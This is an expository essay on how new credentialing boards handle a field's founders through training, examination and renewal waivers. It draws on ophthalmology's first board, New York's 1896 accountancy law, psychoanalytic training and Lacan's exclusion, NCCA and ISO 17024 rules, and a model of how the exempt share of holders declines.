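# Credentialing practitioners in a young field when its founders cannot be excluded

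## What a professional credential is and whom it can exempt

A professional credential is a formal statement by an organisation that a named person has met a stated standard. Accountants, surgeons and crane operators hold credentials, and in most such occupations people did the work for a long time before anyone was certified to do it. A field's founders are the people whose work shaped it before it had its own training programmes or standards, so there was no training in the field for them to complete. Whoever introduces the credential has to decide whether its requirements apply to the founders.

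The American Board of Ophthalmology dates its establishment to 8 May 1916, under the name American Board for Ophthalmic Examinations. When it incorporated the following May, it became the first medical specialty board in the United States. Three medical societies supplied its nine founding directors. Diplomate Digest's *Nine Trailblazers Who Championed Ophthalmology's Independence in Medicine* (2018), a set of profiles from the board's own publication, lists professors of ophthalmology, a surgeon-in-chief, and the translator of a well-known Austrian textbook. None of these men was board-certified in ophthalmology when they first met as a board, because nobody had been certified yet.

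The board held its first examination in Memphis on 13 and 14 December 1916. According to Diplomate Digest (2016), ten physicians wrote answers on embryology, anatomy, pathology and diseases of the eye, and on the second day took an oral examination with patients from the medical school's clinic. The final grade also included laboratory experience and case reports that the board had already reviewed. Seven candidates passed, and the board invited the three who failed to try again. It also certified three other doctors "based on their records", including Edward Jackson, who led the board from 1916 through 1919, according to Diplomate Digest (2019).

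So from the credential's first week, some holders had passed the exam and others had been exempted from it. Jackson's exemption is easy to defend. He had popularised the retinoscope, an instrument for measuring how an eye focuses light, and had launched the country's first postgraduate course in ophthalmology. A patient would probably have learned little from his mark in anatomy, though the three candidates who failed may have objected to his exemption.

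### Credentials, licences, certifications and certificates

"Credential" is a general term. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Basic Guide to Credentialing Terminology* (2020), a glossary from a US membership body for organisations that run credentialing schemes, uses it to cover licensure, certification and educational certificates. A university degree is the most familiar credential. Types of credential differ in who issues them and in what happens to a person who lacks one.

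A licence is legal permission to practise. A government agency or a body created by statute grants it, and the law forbids anyone without one to do the work. Bus drivers, for example, need a licence. A certification is usually voluntary and awarded by a non-government body after an assessment. A car mechanic can get one from a trade institute, but a mechanic without one can still legally change brakes. A certificate of course completion records only that somebody finished a course, such as an afternoon of first aid.

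When a certificate course ends in a test, the test covers what the course taught, as the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program* explains. A certification assesses knowledge the candidate already has, independent of any particular course. In principle, a founder who never attended a class could earn one that requires only this assessment, but few certifications are like this. Ophthalmologists today must complete an accredited residency before the board will admit them to its examinations, a requirement no founder could have met in 1916.

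An American ophthalmologist needs only a state licence to treat patients lawfully, but must hold one before applying to the board for certification. Fisher and Schloss (2016), in *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, point out that no jurisdiction requires board certification, yet it strongly affects hospital privileges, pay and standing among colleagues. They are physicians who campaign against the boards' renewal rules and have reason to stress the burden, but the observation isn't in dispute. A founder who fails to get a licence therefore has to stop practising, while one who fails to get certified loses a title and perhaps, some years later, the access that hospitals or employers have come to attach to it.

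People want credentials because they cannot easily check what they care about. Someone with a cataract cannot assess a surgeon's training, and afterwards may not be able to tell a bad operation from bad luck. According to the American Board of Ophthalmology's *A Legacy of Leadership*, patients had no way of knowing whether a specialist had trained in the specialty, and the founders wanted to give them one. An employer hiring outside her own expertise is in much the same position.

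Ophthalmologists of the period also had a less lofty motive. Fisher and Schloss describe them watching optometrists ask the states for licences to test eyesight, which had become profitable, and looking for a way to set themselves apart from practitioners with less training. Both motives depend on outsiders believing the certificate. If some holders passed a hard examination and others received an identical certificate as a courtesy, a patient learns less from it about either group, even when every exempted person is excellent.

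### What grandfathering waives

Grandfathering means exempting people already in practice from a requirement that newcomers must meet. The phrase comes from Southern US states that, from the 1890s, introduced literacy tests for voters and excused men with an ancestor who had been able to vote. According to NCpedia's *grandfather clause*, North Carolina's version covered anyone who could vote on 1 January 1867, when very few Black people were eligible, and anyone descended from someone who could. The US Supreme Court struck such clauses down in 1915. By 1919, according to the Wordorigins entry *grandfather clause*, an engineering magazine was using the phrase for a provision to spare working engineers from a new licensing law.

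A board can excuse people from training, examination or renewal, and the consequences differ a lot. The American Board of Ophthalmology's present certificate illustrates these three requirements. Under the board's *Rules and Regulations* (2026), the directors who sign it attest that the holder has completed an accepted course of graduate study and clinical work and has passed the board's examinations. Newer certificates also carry an expiration date.

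A **training waiver** excuses a person from the required education but not from the assessment. Boards usually grant it through a practice route, a path to the examination for people who have experience instead of formal training, and usually give that route a closing date. There is a recent example in the care of adults who were born with heart defects. *Toward Providing Equitable Care for Adults with Congenital Heart Disease*, *Toward Providing Equitable Care for Adults with Congenital Heart Disease*

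 reports that the American Board of Internal Medicine held its first examination in this subspecialty in 2015. For the examinations of 2015, 2017 and 2019, a cardiologist could qualify either through a two-year accredited fellowship or by certifying that the work took up a minimum share of his or her clinical time. From 2021 the board admitted only people who had done the fellowship. Before 2015 just 63 cardiologists had completed any level of training in the subspecialty, so a board that insisted on the fellowship from the start would have had very few people to examine. By 2024 there were 508 certified specialists.

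An **examination waiver**, which Jackson received, excuses a person from the assessment itself. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies accredits certification programmes in the United States. Its *Standards for the Accreditation of Certification Programs* (2014) forbid a programme to certify anyone without its examination once it has applied for accreditation. A programme that did so earlier must explain how it evaluated those people and why it found them good enough.

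According to the National Commission for Certifying Agencies' commentary on the rule, programmes commonly exempt only the experts who wrote the first version of the examination. The reason is practical. Another of the commission's standards bars people with access to the confidential questions from sitting the examination until a reasonable period has passed. A founder who helps to write the first examination therefore cannot be a candidate for it, though he could sit a later version. The commission kept both provisions in a 2021 draft revision.

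A **renewal waiver** lets earlier holders keep a credential for life while later holders must renew it. The ophthalmology board issued certificates without a time limit through 30 June 1992, and those issued since then expire after ten years. An ophthalmologist certified in late June 1992 never has to renew, while one certified a week later does, even if both had the same training and passed the same examination.

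This waiver covers everyone who certified before the cut-off, a much larger group than the founders. It can also exempt the people who make the rules from following them. Fisher and Schloss report that among the officials who devised or oversaw the later, stricter renewal requirements in American medicine, 9 per cent had recertified in general medicine and 25 per cent in a subspecialty. Fisher and Schloss want compulsory recertification abolished and presumably chose these figures to embarrass its designers, but the figures are still embarrassing.

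### Two meanings of "no grandfathering"

Official definitions of grandfathering do not settle which of these waivers the word covers. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's glossary defines it as granting a credential without requiring people to meet "the examination and/or other credentialing requirements", which could cover a waiver of almost any requirement. *Grandfathering*, a definition in the US Department of Energy's directives, applies the word to people who receive a certification because they are already in the career field. The *Grandfathering Policy* of the Pediatric Nursing Certification Board (PNCB) in the United States rejects grandfathering outright and uses the word for both certification without the formal examination and the continuation of an old rule for existing cases.

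People who say "no grandfathering" can therefore mean either that everyone must take the examination or that only people with the formal training may be certified.

People who agree on the facts of a programme can still disagree about whether it included grandfathering, because they define the term differently. In 2017, cardiologists who had not done the fellowship could take the congenital heart examination, but they had to pass it. The programme had no grandfathering if the term means skipping the examination, but had it until 2019 if the term means certifying people who lack the training.

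The difference between the two positions matters greatly to founders. Requiring everyone to take the examination inconveniences a founder for a day and may embarrass him with a poor result, but certifying only the formally trained excludes him permanently, however good he is. A strict rule of that sort in 1916 would have excluded Jackson because he lacked the training that he was among the first in the country to provide. A board that announces "no grandfathering" without saying whether it means the examination or the training requirement has not made its most important decision about founders.

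### The choices open to a new board

A board that wants to credential the founders of its field has to waive the training requirement for them. It still has to decide whether and how to check what they know.

A board can exempt founders from its requirements and give them the credential because they were in the field at the start. This is quick and avoids a quarrel with the people whose support the board most needs, but a client can learn nothing about a founder from the credential except length of service. The 1919 engineering magazine justified the exemption clause by the hardship a licensing law would cause people already in the profession. That is a serious argument when they would otherwise lose their livelihoods. It is weaker for a voluntary certification, because founders can keep working without one.

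A credentialing body can examine founders along with everyone else, normally through a practice route. Every holder has then passed the same test, and clients don't need to ask when a practitioner qualified. But founders may fail the test or decline to take it. According to the profiles in Diplomate Digest, Walter Lancaster, one of the nine ophthalmology directors, urged other prominent ophthalmologists to become certified in the board's early years, which suggests that some were slow to do so.

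A credentialing body can also judge founders by their record. The developed form of this is portfolio assessment, in which trained reviewers score documented samples of a practitioner's past work. Unlike an exemption, it allows reviewers to find a record inadequate and turn the applicant down. In practice, though, it can be hard to tell whether a record was judged or the applicant was simply exempted. It helps to know what standard the reviewers applied, whether they were independent of the applicant, and whether they ever rejected anyone. Jackson's case is weak on independence, since he chaired the board that accepted his record. Still, the Memphis examiners did not consider records only for eminent practitioners, as case reports also counted towards the grades of candidates who sat the examination.

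A field can also decline to certify anybody and let clients and employers rely on reputation, publications and references. No founder then needs an exemption that newcomers could resent. This works tolerably where those hiring can judge the work themselves, but eye patients in 1916 could not. Declining to certify would not have kept credentials out of eye care either, because optometrists were already asking state legislatures for their own licences.

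## Why a new credential depends on the field's founders

A certification board in a young field starts with rules but no certified people. It needs the founders to write its standard and endorse it. It also needs them not to oppose it, either by defending their livelihoods before a legislature or by setting up a rival board. The board depends on the founders in these ways whatever it decides about exemptions, which is why they can bargain over requirements that newcomers have to meet.

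### Knowledge

A board must define competent work before it can examine anyone. It usually begins with a job analysis, a study of what practitioners do, and uses the results to write questions and set a cut score, the lowest passing mark. Whoever runs the job analysis must first decide who counts as a practitioner. The question writers must know the right answers, even where no textbook exists yet. To set the cut score, a board commonly asks a panel to judge how a barely competent candidate would do on each question, and the panellists can judge this only if they have met such people.

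Thousands of people could do these jobs in a mature field, but in a new one only the founders and a few people who have worked with them can. A testing company can supply the method for testing candidates, but not the knowledge needed to decide which answers are correct.

Some of what founders know isn't written down either. The American sociologist Harold Wilensky, who studied how occupations become professions, argued that a claim to professional authority rests best on knowledge that is neither so vague that laymen share it nor so narrow that someone could easily program it. Looking back, he considered this his most original point (Wilensky, 1980, *This Week's Citation Classic*). Practitioners learn part of this knowledge from books and the rest from supervised practice and observation, and when a field is new, newcomers have only the founders to observe.

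A new credential depends less on the field's founders when a board can measure results. A board with records of several hundred cataract operations can often spot a bad surgeon, whatever the founders think of him. When nobody can measure results, the founders' opinion of what counts as good work becomes the standard, even where that opinion is mistaken.

### Reputation, and what happens when competent people abstain

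A hospital that has never heard of a new certificate may well have heard of the best-known people in the field. It has reason to take the certificate seriously if they hold it, even before it has any experience of certified staff, and reason to question it if they stay away, as some senior American ethics consultants did when a certification for their work began in 2018.

Abstention also changes what an employer can learn from a missing credential. Suppose a field has 150 practitioners, 100 of them competent, and an exam that every competent candidate passes and every incompetent one fails. If all 100 competent people take it, the 50 without the credential are all incompetent, so an employer can safely turn them away.

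Now suppose that 40 of the 100 competent people don't apply. The board certifies 60 people and leaves 90 uncertified, of whom 40 (44 per cent) are competent. An employer who knew nothing about a job applicant would put the chance of competence at 67 per cent (100 in 150), so lacking the credential is still evidence of incompetence, but only weak evidence. An employer who hires only certified people now passes over two-fifths of the competent workforce.

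The abstentions don't make the certificate less reliable here, since everyone who holds it is still competent. If *a* competent people abstain, they make up *a* / (50 + *a*) of the uncertified. That share rises fastest at the beginning, with the first ten abstainers taking it from zero to 17 per cent. Real examinations are also imperfect. If ten of the 50 incompetent people pass while the 40 abstain, 86 per cent of the certified are competent and so are half of the uncertified.

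The 40 abstainers would confuse employers more if they were obscure than if they were founders whom every employer knows by name. Employers can set well-known founders aside and judge the other 50 uncertified people as before.

But famous abstainers have followers. When no competent person abstains, an unknown practitioner without the credential looks incompetent, so she has a strong reason to pay the fee and sit the examination. When many abstain, her reason is weaker, and if she stays away too it becomes weaker still for the next person. A credential could plausibly settle into near-universal use or into irrelevance from much the same starting point, depending on what a few prominent people do in the first years. (This is an argument from arithmetic and incentives, and a field with one dominant employer that insisted on the credential could escape it.)

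### Livelihoods and rival bodies

People who already earn a living from a trade resist a rule that would stop them. They argue that such a rule would be unfair because they built their practices under the rules of the time, and that a licensing law that closed most existing practices on its first day would leave clients without service. They also have a political advantage because they know they stand to lose, while most of the future clients who might benefit from a stricter rule don't know that they will ever need the service.

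Psychoanalysis, the talking treatment that Sigmund Freud developed in Vienna, faced this dispute early. In 1925 its leaders set up an international committee to write training guidelines. According to the British Psychoanalytical Society's *Ernest Jones plays central role*, the committee's main problem was whether to admit "lay analysts", who had no medical training. Freud wanted to admit them, but several American and German members did not. The British society already had many lay analysts, so its members had to consider what a medical requirement would mean for their colleagues as well as for applicants.

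A voluntary credential doesn't threaten livelihoods as a licence does, but it has no legal monopoly, so an excluded founder can start a rival body. He already has what a new board finds hardest to get, which is the knowledge to write a standard and a reputation that employers recognise. A founder refused a licence can't get around the refusal by starting a rival, because a private body can't make his work legal. Founders can therefore make a stronger threat to leave when the credential is voluntary, even though they have less reason to complain about lost income.

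A threat to leave can succeed without anyone leaving. American analysts wanted to restrict psychoanalysis to physicians, and Freud opposed them. According to *Training Analysis*, a history of how psychoanalysts train (Innamorati and Sarracino, 2012), he gave way when Abraham Brill warned that the Americans would otherwise all leave the International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA) together. In other fields the rival body does form, as it did in American emergency medicine.

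### Old hands and trained newcomers

The founders' bargaining position weakens as a field produces people who have taken the course. Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone*, made this part of a general account of how professions form. He examined the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence. People start doing the work full-time. Somebody opens a training school, and universities later take over the training. Practitioners form local associations, then a national one. The association seeks legal protection for the work or the title, and finally adopts a formal code of ethics.

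Conflict arises when the association forms. Its early leaders tend to be people who pushed for the prescribed training, together with the first graduates, and they want to separate the competent from the incompetent. This puts them at odds with practitioners who learned on the job and are loyal to the place where they work. The newcomers, who have taken the prescribed course, will practise wherever the work takes them. Wilensky treats this conflict as an ordinary stage of a profession's development. A waiver for existing practitioners is one way to settle it.

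The contrast goes back to Everett Hughes, a sociologist of work at the University of Chicago. In the 1950s he distinguished an occupation's "home guard", who make their careers in one place, from its "itinerants", who advance by moving. Wilensky linked this distinction about mobility to schooling. Hughes had also described how the first people in a new line of work come from other occupations and then set up schools for their successors.

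Founders can take either side of this conflict. Some, like Edward Jackson in ophthalmology, start the first courses themselves. A founder who teaches the new course may side with its graduates against his own contemporaries. The early practitioners with the most to lose are often competent but little known, and they have much less bargaining power than the founders.

Later sociologists accept parts of this account but doubt that the stages come in a fixed order. Wilensky himself allowed for exceptions, which he attributed to the power struggles found in all occupations. Abbott raised a deeper objection in *The System of Professions*, arguing in effect that one cannot explain a profession by looking at it alone. He studied professions in England, France and America as a system in which each group's fortunes depend on what its competitors do. *The professions as an object of study* (2008),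 an Understanding Society blog post on this literature, mentions Abbott's attention to the struggle between social workers and psychiatrists.

American ophthalmology fits Abbott's approach fairly well, because its founders were worried about optometrists when they set up their board. Sociologists still look for Wilensky's milestones when they study an occupation, but Abbott's work gives good reason not to predict the next milestone from the last. The conflict between experienced practitioners and trained newcomers doesn't depend on the milestones occurring in a fixed order. It can arise whenever some practitioners have taken a course and others with equal or greater experience have not.

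### Who certifies the first certifiers?

An examiner should be competent in the subject, and the usual evidence is that she holds the credential herself. Somebody must have examined her, and somebody else must have examined that person. The chain begins with people whom nobody certified, of whom American ophthalmology had nine.

The first certifiers can be competent despite this regress. Jackson knew how to use a retinoscope before any board existed. But a field cannot treat the credential as the only acceptable evidence of competence, because the first judgement has to rest on something else.

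The central requirement for qualifying as a psychoanalyst is the training analysis, in which the candidate undergoes psychoanalysis with an experienced analyst. This requirement is awkward for a founder, who can take a written examination late in life but needs somebody qualified to conduct a training analysis.

At first, nobody required psychoanalysts to be analyzed themselves. *Training Analysis*, an entry in the psychoanalysis wiki No Subject, quotes Freud's advice in 1909 that anyone who wanted to become an analyst should study their own dreams. By 1912 he was recommending analysis by someone with expert knowledge, an idea he credited to the Zurich group around Carl Jung, then his expected successor. At the psychoanalytic congress of 1925, Max Eitingon, a follower of Freud's in Berlin, presented formal rules that included a personal analysis, theoretical seminars and supervised cases.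 According to No Subject, the requirement became official only in 1926. Innamorati and Sarracino describe the Berlin institute as the first to adopt the whole scheme, and by Eitingon's own account Vienna and London had followed by 1927.

Innamorati and Sarracino report that neither Freud nor Jung had a real training analysis, and that when the two tried to analyse each other, the attempt soon failed. The analysts who came next had little more. Eitingon's analysis seems to have consisted of walks around Vienna with Freud over a few weeks in autumn 1909, and Innamorati and Sarracino suspect that analysts only later decided to call this training. Hanns Sachs, who became one of the first full-time training analysts, had still not been analysed in 1910, when a colleague marvelled at how much he understood without it.

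A field can stop the regress by having an outside authority, such as a ministry, a university or an older profession, appoint the first certifiers. The three medical societies that chose the ophthalmology board's directors did something like this, though the directors were themselves leading eye doctors. An outside authority gives the appointments legitimacy and perhaps some independence, but it still has to rely on people who know the field. An official who asks around for the best people in a new field will mostly hear the founders' names.

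Founders can also recognise one another, which is quick. Their recognition has some value as evidence if they are rivals who would object to a weak colleague, but much less if they are friends. In 1910 Freud wanted to reserve the title of psychoanalyst for people who had learned the method within his circle and made progress in analysing themselves. Under such a rule, a practitioner who falls out with the circle risks losing the title, whatever his skill. Friendships can also affect who is credited with a requirement. Innamorati and Sarracino think that Freud, after breaking with Jung, moved the credit for training analysis to another follower, Hermann Nunberg, for political reasons. Nunberg did propose making it compulsory in 1918, but Freud had already praised the Zurich group for the idea.

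A third solution is for the founders to certify a second group, which later examines the founders with questions they haven't seen. Unlike with the other two solutions, a founder can fail. But the examiners are likely to be the founder's former students and may hesitate to fail him. If they do fail him, people may blame the examination, particularly if he is better known than the board.

Without a later check, the first certifiers pass their mistakes on to the people they train. Edward Glover, an analyst and a severe critic of the system, pointed out that when a candidate disputes his training analyst's theories, the analyst may treat the objection as "resistance", a symptom to overcome. The candidate's career depends on satisfying that analyst. Innamorati and Sarracino add that the senior analysts who defend the training analysis requirement earn good money from it, and that nobody has seriously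 tried to measure its effects. They are openly critical of the institutes, but an institute with good results would presumably have published them.

### What it cost to exclude Jacques Lacan

Psychoanalysts exempted Freud from their later training requirement without much argument. They were far less accommodating to Jacques Lacan, a psychiatrist who became the most famous analyst in France. Lacan was a founder of one French society and of a school of thought, but not of psychoanalysis, and he began his career after Eitingon's rules were in place. His case is good evidence of what can happen when a credentialing body shuts out someone with a large following, but we can learn little from it about people who missed the training because it didn't exist.

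Lang, who was a party to the dispute, gives a careful history of it in *Société Française de Psychanalyse*. In 1953 Lacan and several colleagues left the Paris Psychoanalytic Society after a quarrel about training and formed the French Society of Psychoanalysis. They hadn't realised that leaving would end their membership of the International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA), and they spent ten years trying to get back in. The IPA turned them down in 1959. In 1961 it gave the society provisional status as a study group, with recommendations on training that challenged the practices of Lacan and another founder, Françoise Dolto. In July 1963 six of Lacan's analysands, including Lang, proposed a compromise. The IPA's executive instead hardened its terms and demanded that the society exclude both Lacan and Dolto from all training.

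The society complied that autumn by striking Lacan from its list of training analysts. No Subject dates this to 13 October 1963, while EPhEP, a French school of psychopathology, puts the final decision in November. He could still treat patients, but he lost the right to train analysts whom the IPA would recognise, and he regarded this as excommunication.

The International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA) had a reasonable case against Lacan. He conducted an unusually large number of training analyses, in sessions far shorter than the customary 45 minutes, and he went on doing so after years of warnings and promises. The *IPA Standards and Criteria for Qualification and admission to membership* still specify four or five sessions a week of 45 or 50 minutes each. *Jacques Lacan and French psychiatry*, an editorial by the French psychiatrist Lebovici (1983), calls the exclusion necessary "for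 ethical reasons", above all because the sessions were extremely short. Lebovici plainly disliked Lacan and his followers, but the short sessions were real, and Lacan defended them as a technique.

An exemption for Lacan would also have been hard to limit to him, because he was a training analyst and every candidate he analyzed would have finished with an analysis that fell short of the standard. But the IPA had no evidence that longer sessions produced better analysts. It was enforcing a convention, and Lacan, whom it wanted to remove, was attracting more students than the analysts who followed it.

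Lacan founded his own school on 21 June 1964. In *The Founding Act* (Lacan, 1964), he announces that he does so "as alone as I have always been in my relation to the psychoanalytic cause" and that he will direct it personally for the next four years, though the school had about 100 members at its foundation, according to No Subject. In the act's preamble, available in English as the Lacan Circle's *JL Preamble to Founding Act 1964* (1964), he points out that his followers could have had international recognition by disowning his teaching, and chose not to.

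The membership figures give an idea of the loss. When the French society dissolved in January 1965, it had 20 permanent members, 25 associates and 80 candidates, by Lang's count. The successor that the IPA recognised began with ten accredited members, 18 associates and about 30 students, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Association Psychanalytique de France*. Those who didn't join it may not all have gone to Lacan, but his school had more than 600 members by January 1980. The recognised association had 34 accredited members in 1999.

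The IPA kept its standard and got a French society that followed it, but it lost any say over how a large share of French analysts trained. Lebovici complains that Lacanian psychotherapists with no clinical training had spread across France. If that is right, patients there were less protected after Lacan's exclusion than one would expect from the IPA's rules, though nobody can say how many of these psychotherapists would have trained properly had he stayed.

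Lacan had just lost the right to certify analysts elsewhere, and he then had to decide who could certify them in the school he had founded. His *Proposition du 9 octobre 1967* (Lacan, 1967) makes the analyst's own initiative the starting principle and allows the school to testify afterwards that the person's training was sufficient. In principle, this ends the regress, because nobody needs a certified predecessor to begin. But Lebovici writes that candidates for membership went through a long assessment and that Lacan made the final decision to accept them. Before the decade ended, about twenty members had left in a dispute over how the school accredited its analysts.

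## How grandfather clauses work and how long their effects last

A board that exempts its founders needs a written rule that states who qualifies, which requirement they can skip and when applications close. The rule should also state whether the exemption expires and whether outsiders can find out who received it. If the board gets these details wrong, a clause meant for a few founders can cover most of a field for decades.

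### New York's accountancy law of 1896

In April 1896 New York became the first American state to create the title of certified public accountant. Applicants had to be over 21, of good moral character, and either US citizens or people who had declared their intention to become citizens. They also had to pass an examination run by the regents of the University of the State of New York. But the regents could waive the examination for anyone who had practised on his own account as a public accountant in New York for more than a year before the law passed, if he applied in writing within a year after it passed.

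The year of practice had to come before the law, so someone who heard about the new title and opened an office in the summer of 1896 could not use the waiver. If a board counts experience gained after it announces a credential, it gives people a reason to enter the field before the deadline, and the exempt group keeps growing until then.

The clause also required practice "on his own account," so an accountant who had spent twenty years on another man's staff had to sit the examination, while one who had run a small office for thirteen months could ask the regents to excuse him. People who draft these clauses like to use time served because it is easy to check, but it is poor evidence of skill.

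The waiver is harder to classify because its wording let the regents either judge each founder's record or approve everyone with the right dates.

A window as short as one year puts pressure on founders who would rather stay away. An eminent accountant who ignored the new title in 1896 could not change his mind in 1898 without sitting the examination alongside his juniors. A board that keeps the window open indefinitely loses this pressure.

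The certificate did not expire, so a man who got it through the waiver at thirty could still have been using it at seventy. He also used the same title as someone who had passed the examination, so clients could not tell from the title who had been tested.

The law reserved the title but let uncertified accountants keep working, so nobody needed the waiver to protect his livelihood. The waiver was probably meant more to ensure that some established accountants held the new title.

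### What the US accreditor allows

An American certification programme that seeks accreditation from the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) must meet every one of the commission's standards, according to *A Review of the Newly Adopted NCCA Standards* by Bontempo, who helped revise the standards in 2014. Accreditation is voluntary, but some regulators insist on it. Bontempo cites a 2010 federal rule that requires construction crane operators to be certified by an accredited provider, and a Californian rule that requires addiction counsellors to be certified by an NCCA-accredited programme. A programme that loses accreditation over its exemptions could therefore lose most of its candidates.

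The commission's Standard 8 bans examination waivers after a programme has applied for accreditation. The ban dates from the 2014 edition or earlier and seems to have passed unchanged from the 2021 draft into the current edition. The last round of public consultation concerned five other standards (NCCA, 2021). *NCCA Standards Revision Updates* (Fandel, Fabrey and colleagues) lists only changes on reciprocity, the recognition of another body's certificates, for Standard 8 in the adopted edition.

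The revision committee approved the new edition in October 2021, and the commission has applied it since the application deadline of 31 January 2023. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence announces new editions on its web page *NCCA Standards and Revisions*, which lists no later edition.

Standard 8 sets a closing date for examination waivers but does not limit their number. The programme chooses that date by deciding when to apply. If a programme exempted 300 practitioners a month before applying, it would be far outside the common practice of exempting only the examination's authors, but Standard 8 would require only an explanation. That explanation may not get much scrutiny. Bontempo remarks that the commission lacks the scope and capacity to evaluate thoroughly the rationales that programmes must supply for their policies.

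Even so, the commission clearly dislikes the practice. Its 2014 glossary defines grandfathering as certification without the formal examination and adds that it "has limited defensibility". The Pediatric Nursing Certification Board (PNCB) cites this remark as a reason for its ban on grandfathering.

That definition does not cover training waivers, and the commission has no equivalent rule against them. A programme must give a rationale for every eligibility requirement and must not limit access unreasonably. A young board that demanded a course none of its founders could have taken would probably find these rules harder to meet than one that opened a practice route.

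Standard 8 may also allow programmes to judge founders by their record. The 2014 glossary defines an examination as any assessment process or method that determines whether a candidate meets the criteria. A scored portfolio could presumably qualify, though the programme would have to train its raters and show that they scored consistently. A committee's agreement that somebody was distinguished would not be enough.

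Without safeguards, a board could use reciprocity to get round the rule by letting a friendly organisation certify the founders without an examination and then recognising its certificates. To prevent such abuses, the commission requires evidence that the two programmes' content, examination results and renewal rules are comparable. Bontempo was concerned about a different abuse, in which one programme "kidnaps" the certified members of another.

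### Who can see the exemption

The commission requires more openness about renewal waivers than about examination waivers. In 2014 it asked a programme that had excused some holders from its current renewal rules to explain how those holders would keep their knowledge up to date. The 2021 draft replaced this request with a requirement to identify the excused holders publicly. Fandel and colleagues confirm that the adopted edition includes this requirement.

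Standard 8 requires a programme to justify its examination waivers to the commission, but not to tell the public who received them. So although a client can find out that a practitioner certified in 1990 never has to renew, they may be unable to find out that another never took the examination. The missing information seems more important, since the first practitioner did pass an examination.

An outsider can sometimes work out how many people a programme exempted. The commission requires programmes to publish annual figures for candidates examined, passes, failures and current holders. If a new programme reports 80 passes and 110 holders after its first year, it must have certified about 30 people some other way. The subtraction doesn't show who they were, and it stops working after a few years, as holders retire or let their certificates lapse.

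Renewal doesn't necessarily make up for a waived examination. The commission requires certificates to expire, but lets programmes base renewal on continuing education, self-assessment or a portfolio instead of another examination. A founder who skipped the first examination could renew every five years by attending conferences and remain untested for a whole career.

A board can exempt founders from the examination only until their first renewal, when they have to pass the current version. This would suit the experts who could not take the first version because they had written its questions. By then the board should have enough new questions to examine them fairly.

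The board should announce the expiry at the start. The commission recognises a need to keep "the contract made with earlier certificants", and people who accepted a certificate for life can reasonably complain if the board later adds an end date. They are also likely to be influential by then.

### ISO/IEC 17024

ISO/IEC 17024, the international counterpart to the commission's standards, sets requirements for bodies that certify people. The International Organization for Standardization published the third edition in March 2026 (ISO, 2026). Accreditation under the 2012 edition loses international recognition after 27 March 2029, according to the transition policy of IAS, one of the bodies that accredit certifiers (IAS, 2026).

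The commission regulates exemptions directly, while ISO's definition of a certified person leaves little room for them. The draft of the third edition defines a certified person as one who "has fulfilled and continues to fulfil the certification requirements" (ISO, 2025). A founder whom a board has simply excused from the examination does not meet this definition.

But the certification scheme sets the requirements, and the certifying body may own the scheme. The body could try to write a separate requirement for early practitioners, such as an oral examination on their past cases, and then certify the founders for meeting it. An oral examination would fit ISO's definition of an examination, which covers written, oral, practical and observational methods.

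The body would still have to show that the arrangement was fair. The draft requires fair policies for all applicants, candidates and certified people, and defines fairness as an equal opportunity for success. A newcomer facing a difficult written exam could reasonably object if every founder qualified through a friendly conversation. The draft also prohibits restricting certification to members of an association or group, so a society of founders could not reserve the credential for its members. These provisions make it hard to defend exempting founders from assessment entirely, but they do not settle how far a founder's assessment may differ from a newcomer's.

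The draft's foreword lists two main changes in the 2026 revision, new rules on certifiers' use of artificial intelligence and an update to wording shared with related standards, so the revision was apparently not about this problem.

### How quickly the exempt share falls

Even a permanent exemption matters less as exempted practitioners retire and newcomers pass the examination. Suppose a board exempts *N* people on the day it opens, and each year a fraction *d* of all credential holders leaves while *n* people pass the examination and join.

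After *t* years, *N*(1 − *d*)ᵗ exempt holders remain. The examined holders are the *n* who have just joined, the *n*(1 − *d*) who remain from the year before, and so on back to the first year. This series adds up to *n*(1 − (1 − *d*)ᵗ)/*d*, so the exempt share of all holders is:

*N*(1 − *d*)ᵗ / [*N*(1 − *d*)ᵗ + *n*(1 − (1 − *d*)ᵗ)/*d*]

If a board exempts 300 people from its examination, loses 5 per cent of its holders a year and certifies 60 newcomers a year, it will have about 180 exempt holders and 482 examined ones after ten years. The exempt share is then 27 per cent, and it falls to 12 per cent after twenty years. The table compares this board with one that attracts fewer newcomers and one that exempts only 15 people, about the size of a panel of examination authors.

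| Years since launch | 300 exempt, 60 newcomers a year | 300 exempt, 15 newcomers a year | 15 exempt, 60 newcomers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 77% | 4% |
| 10 | 27% | 60% | 2% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 1% |
| 30 | 6% | 21% | under 1% |

In the middle column, the 15 newcomers a year only replace the people who leave, so the total stays at 300. The exempt share then falls no faster than the founders retire, and they remain a majority for more than thirteen years. A board that expects rapid growth can reasonably grant a generous waiver, but it must keep the waiver even if the growth doesn't come. Limiting the exemption to the examination's authors is safer because it works even if the forecast is wrong.

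The formula assumes that both groups leave at the same rate. Exempt holders may well leave more slowly if they never have to renew, while some examined holders let their certificates lapse. If 3 per cent of the exempt group and 5 per cent of the examined group leave each year, the exempt share in the first example is 17 per cent after twenty years instead of 12. A group of founders close to retirement would shrink faster than the formula predicts.

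The exempt share's effect on clients depends on how good the exempt practitioners are. Suppose 80 per cent of exempt holders and 95 per cent of examined holders meet the standard. At launch, when every holder is exempt, 80 per cent of all holders meet it. In the first example, this rises to 91 per cent after ten years and 93 per cent after twenty.

By year ten only 9 per cent of all holders fall below the standard, but the exempt group, which makes up 27 per cent of holders, accounts for 60 per cent of those who fall short. If a public register showed who had passed the examination, a client could choose from that group and reduce her risk of getting someone below the standard from 9 per cent to 5 per cent. The register can therefore give clients much of the benefit of dilution before dilution has taken place.

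These percentages are invented, and the founders may be better than the people who come after them. If 95 per cent of exempt practitioners and 80 per cent of examined ones met the standard, the overall figure would fall from 95 to 84 per cent in ten years as examined practitioners came to make up more of the field. Only measuring the effects on quality can show which case applies to a given field.

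### Seniority

The formula counts every holder equally, but exempt holders are the oldest members of the field and tend to occupy its senior posts. If each handled twice as many cases as an examined holder, they would handle 43 per cent of the cases in year ten of the first example, despite being 27 per cent of the holders.

Exempt practitioners also train newcomers. Examiners may notice when a trainee has learned too little, but they are less likely to notice a mistake that they share. The formula fixes the proportion of examined holders who meet the standard at 95 per cent, but that proportion depends partly on how exempt practitioners teach and what they think the standard should be.

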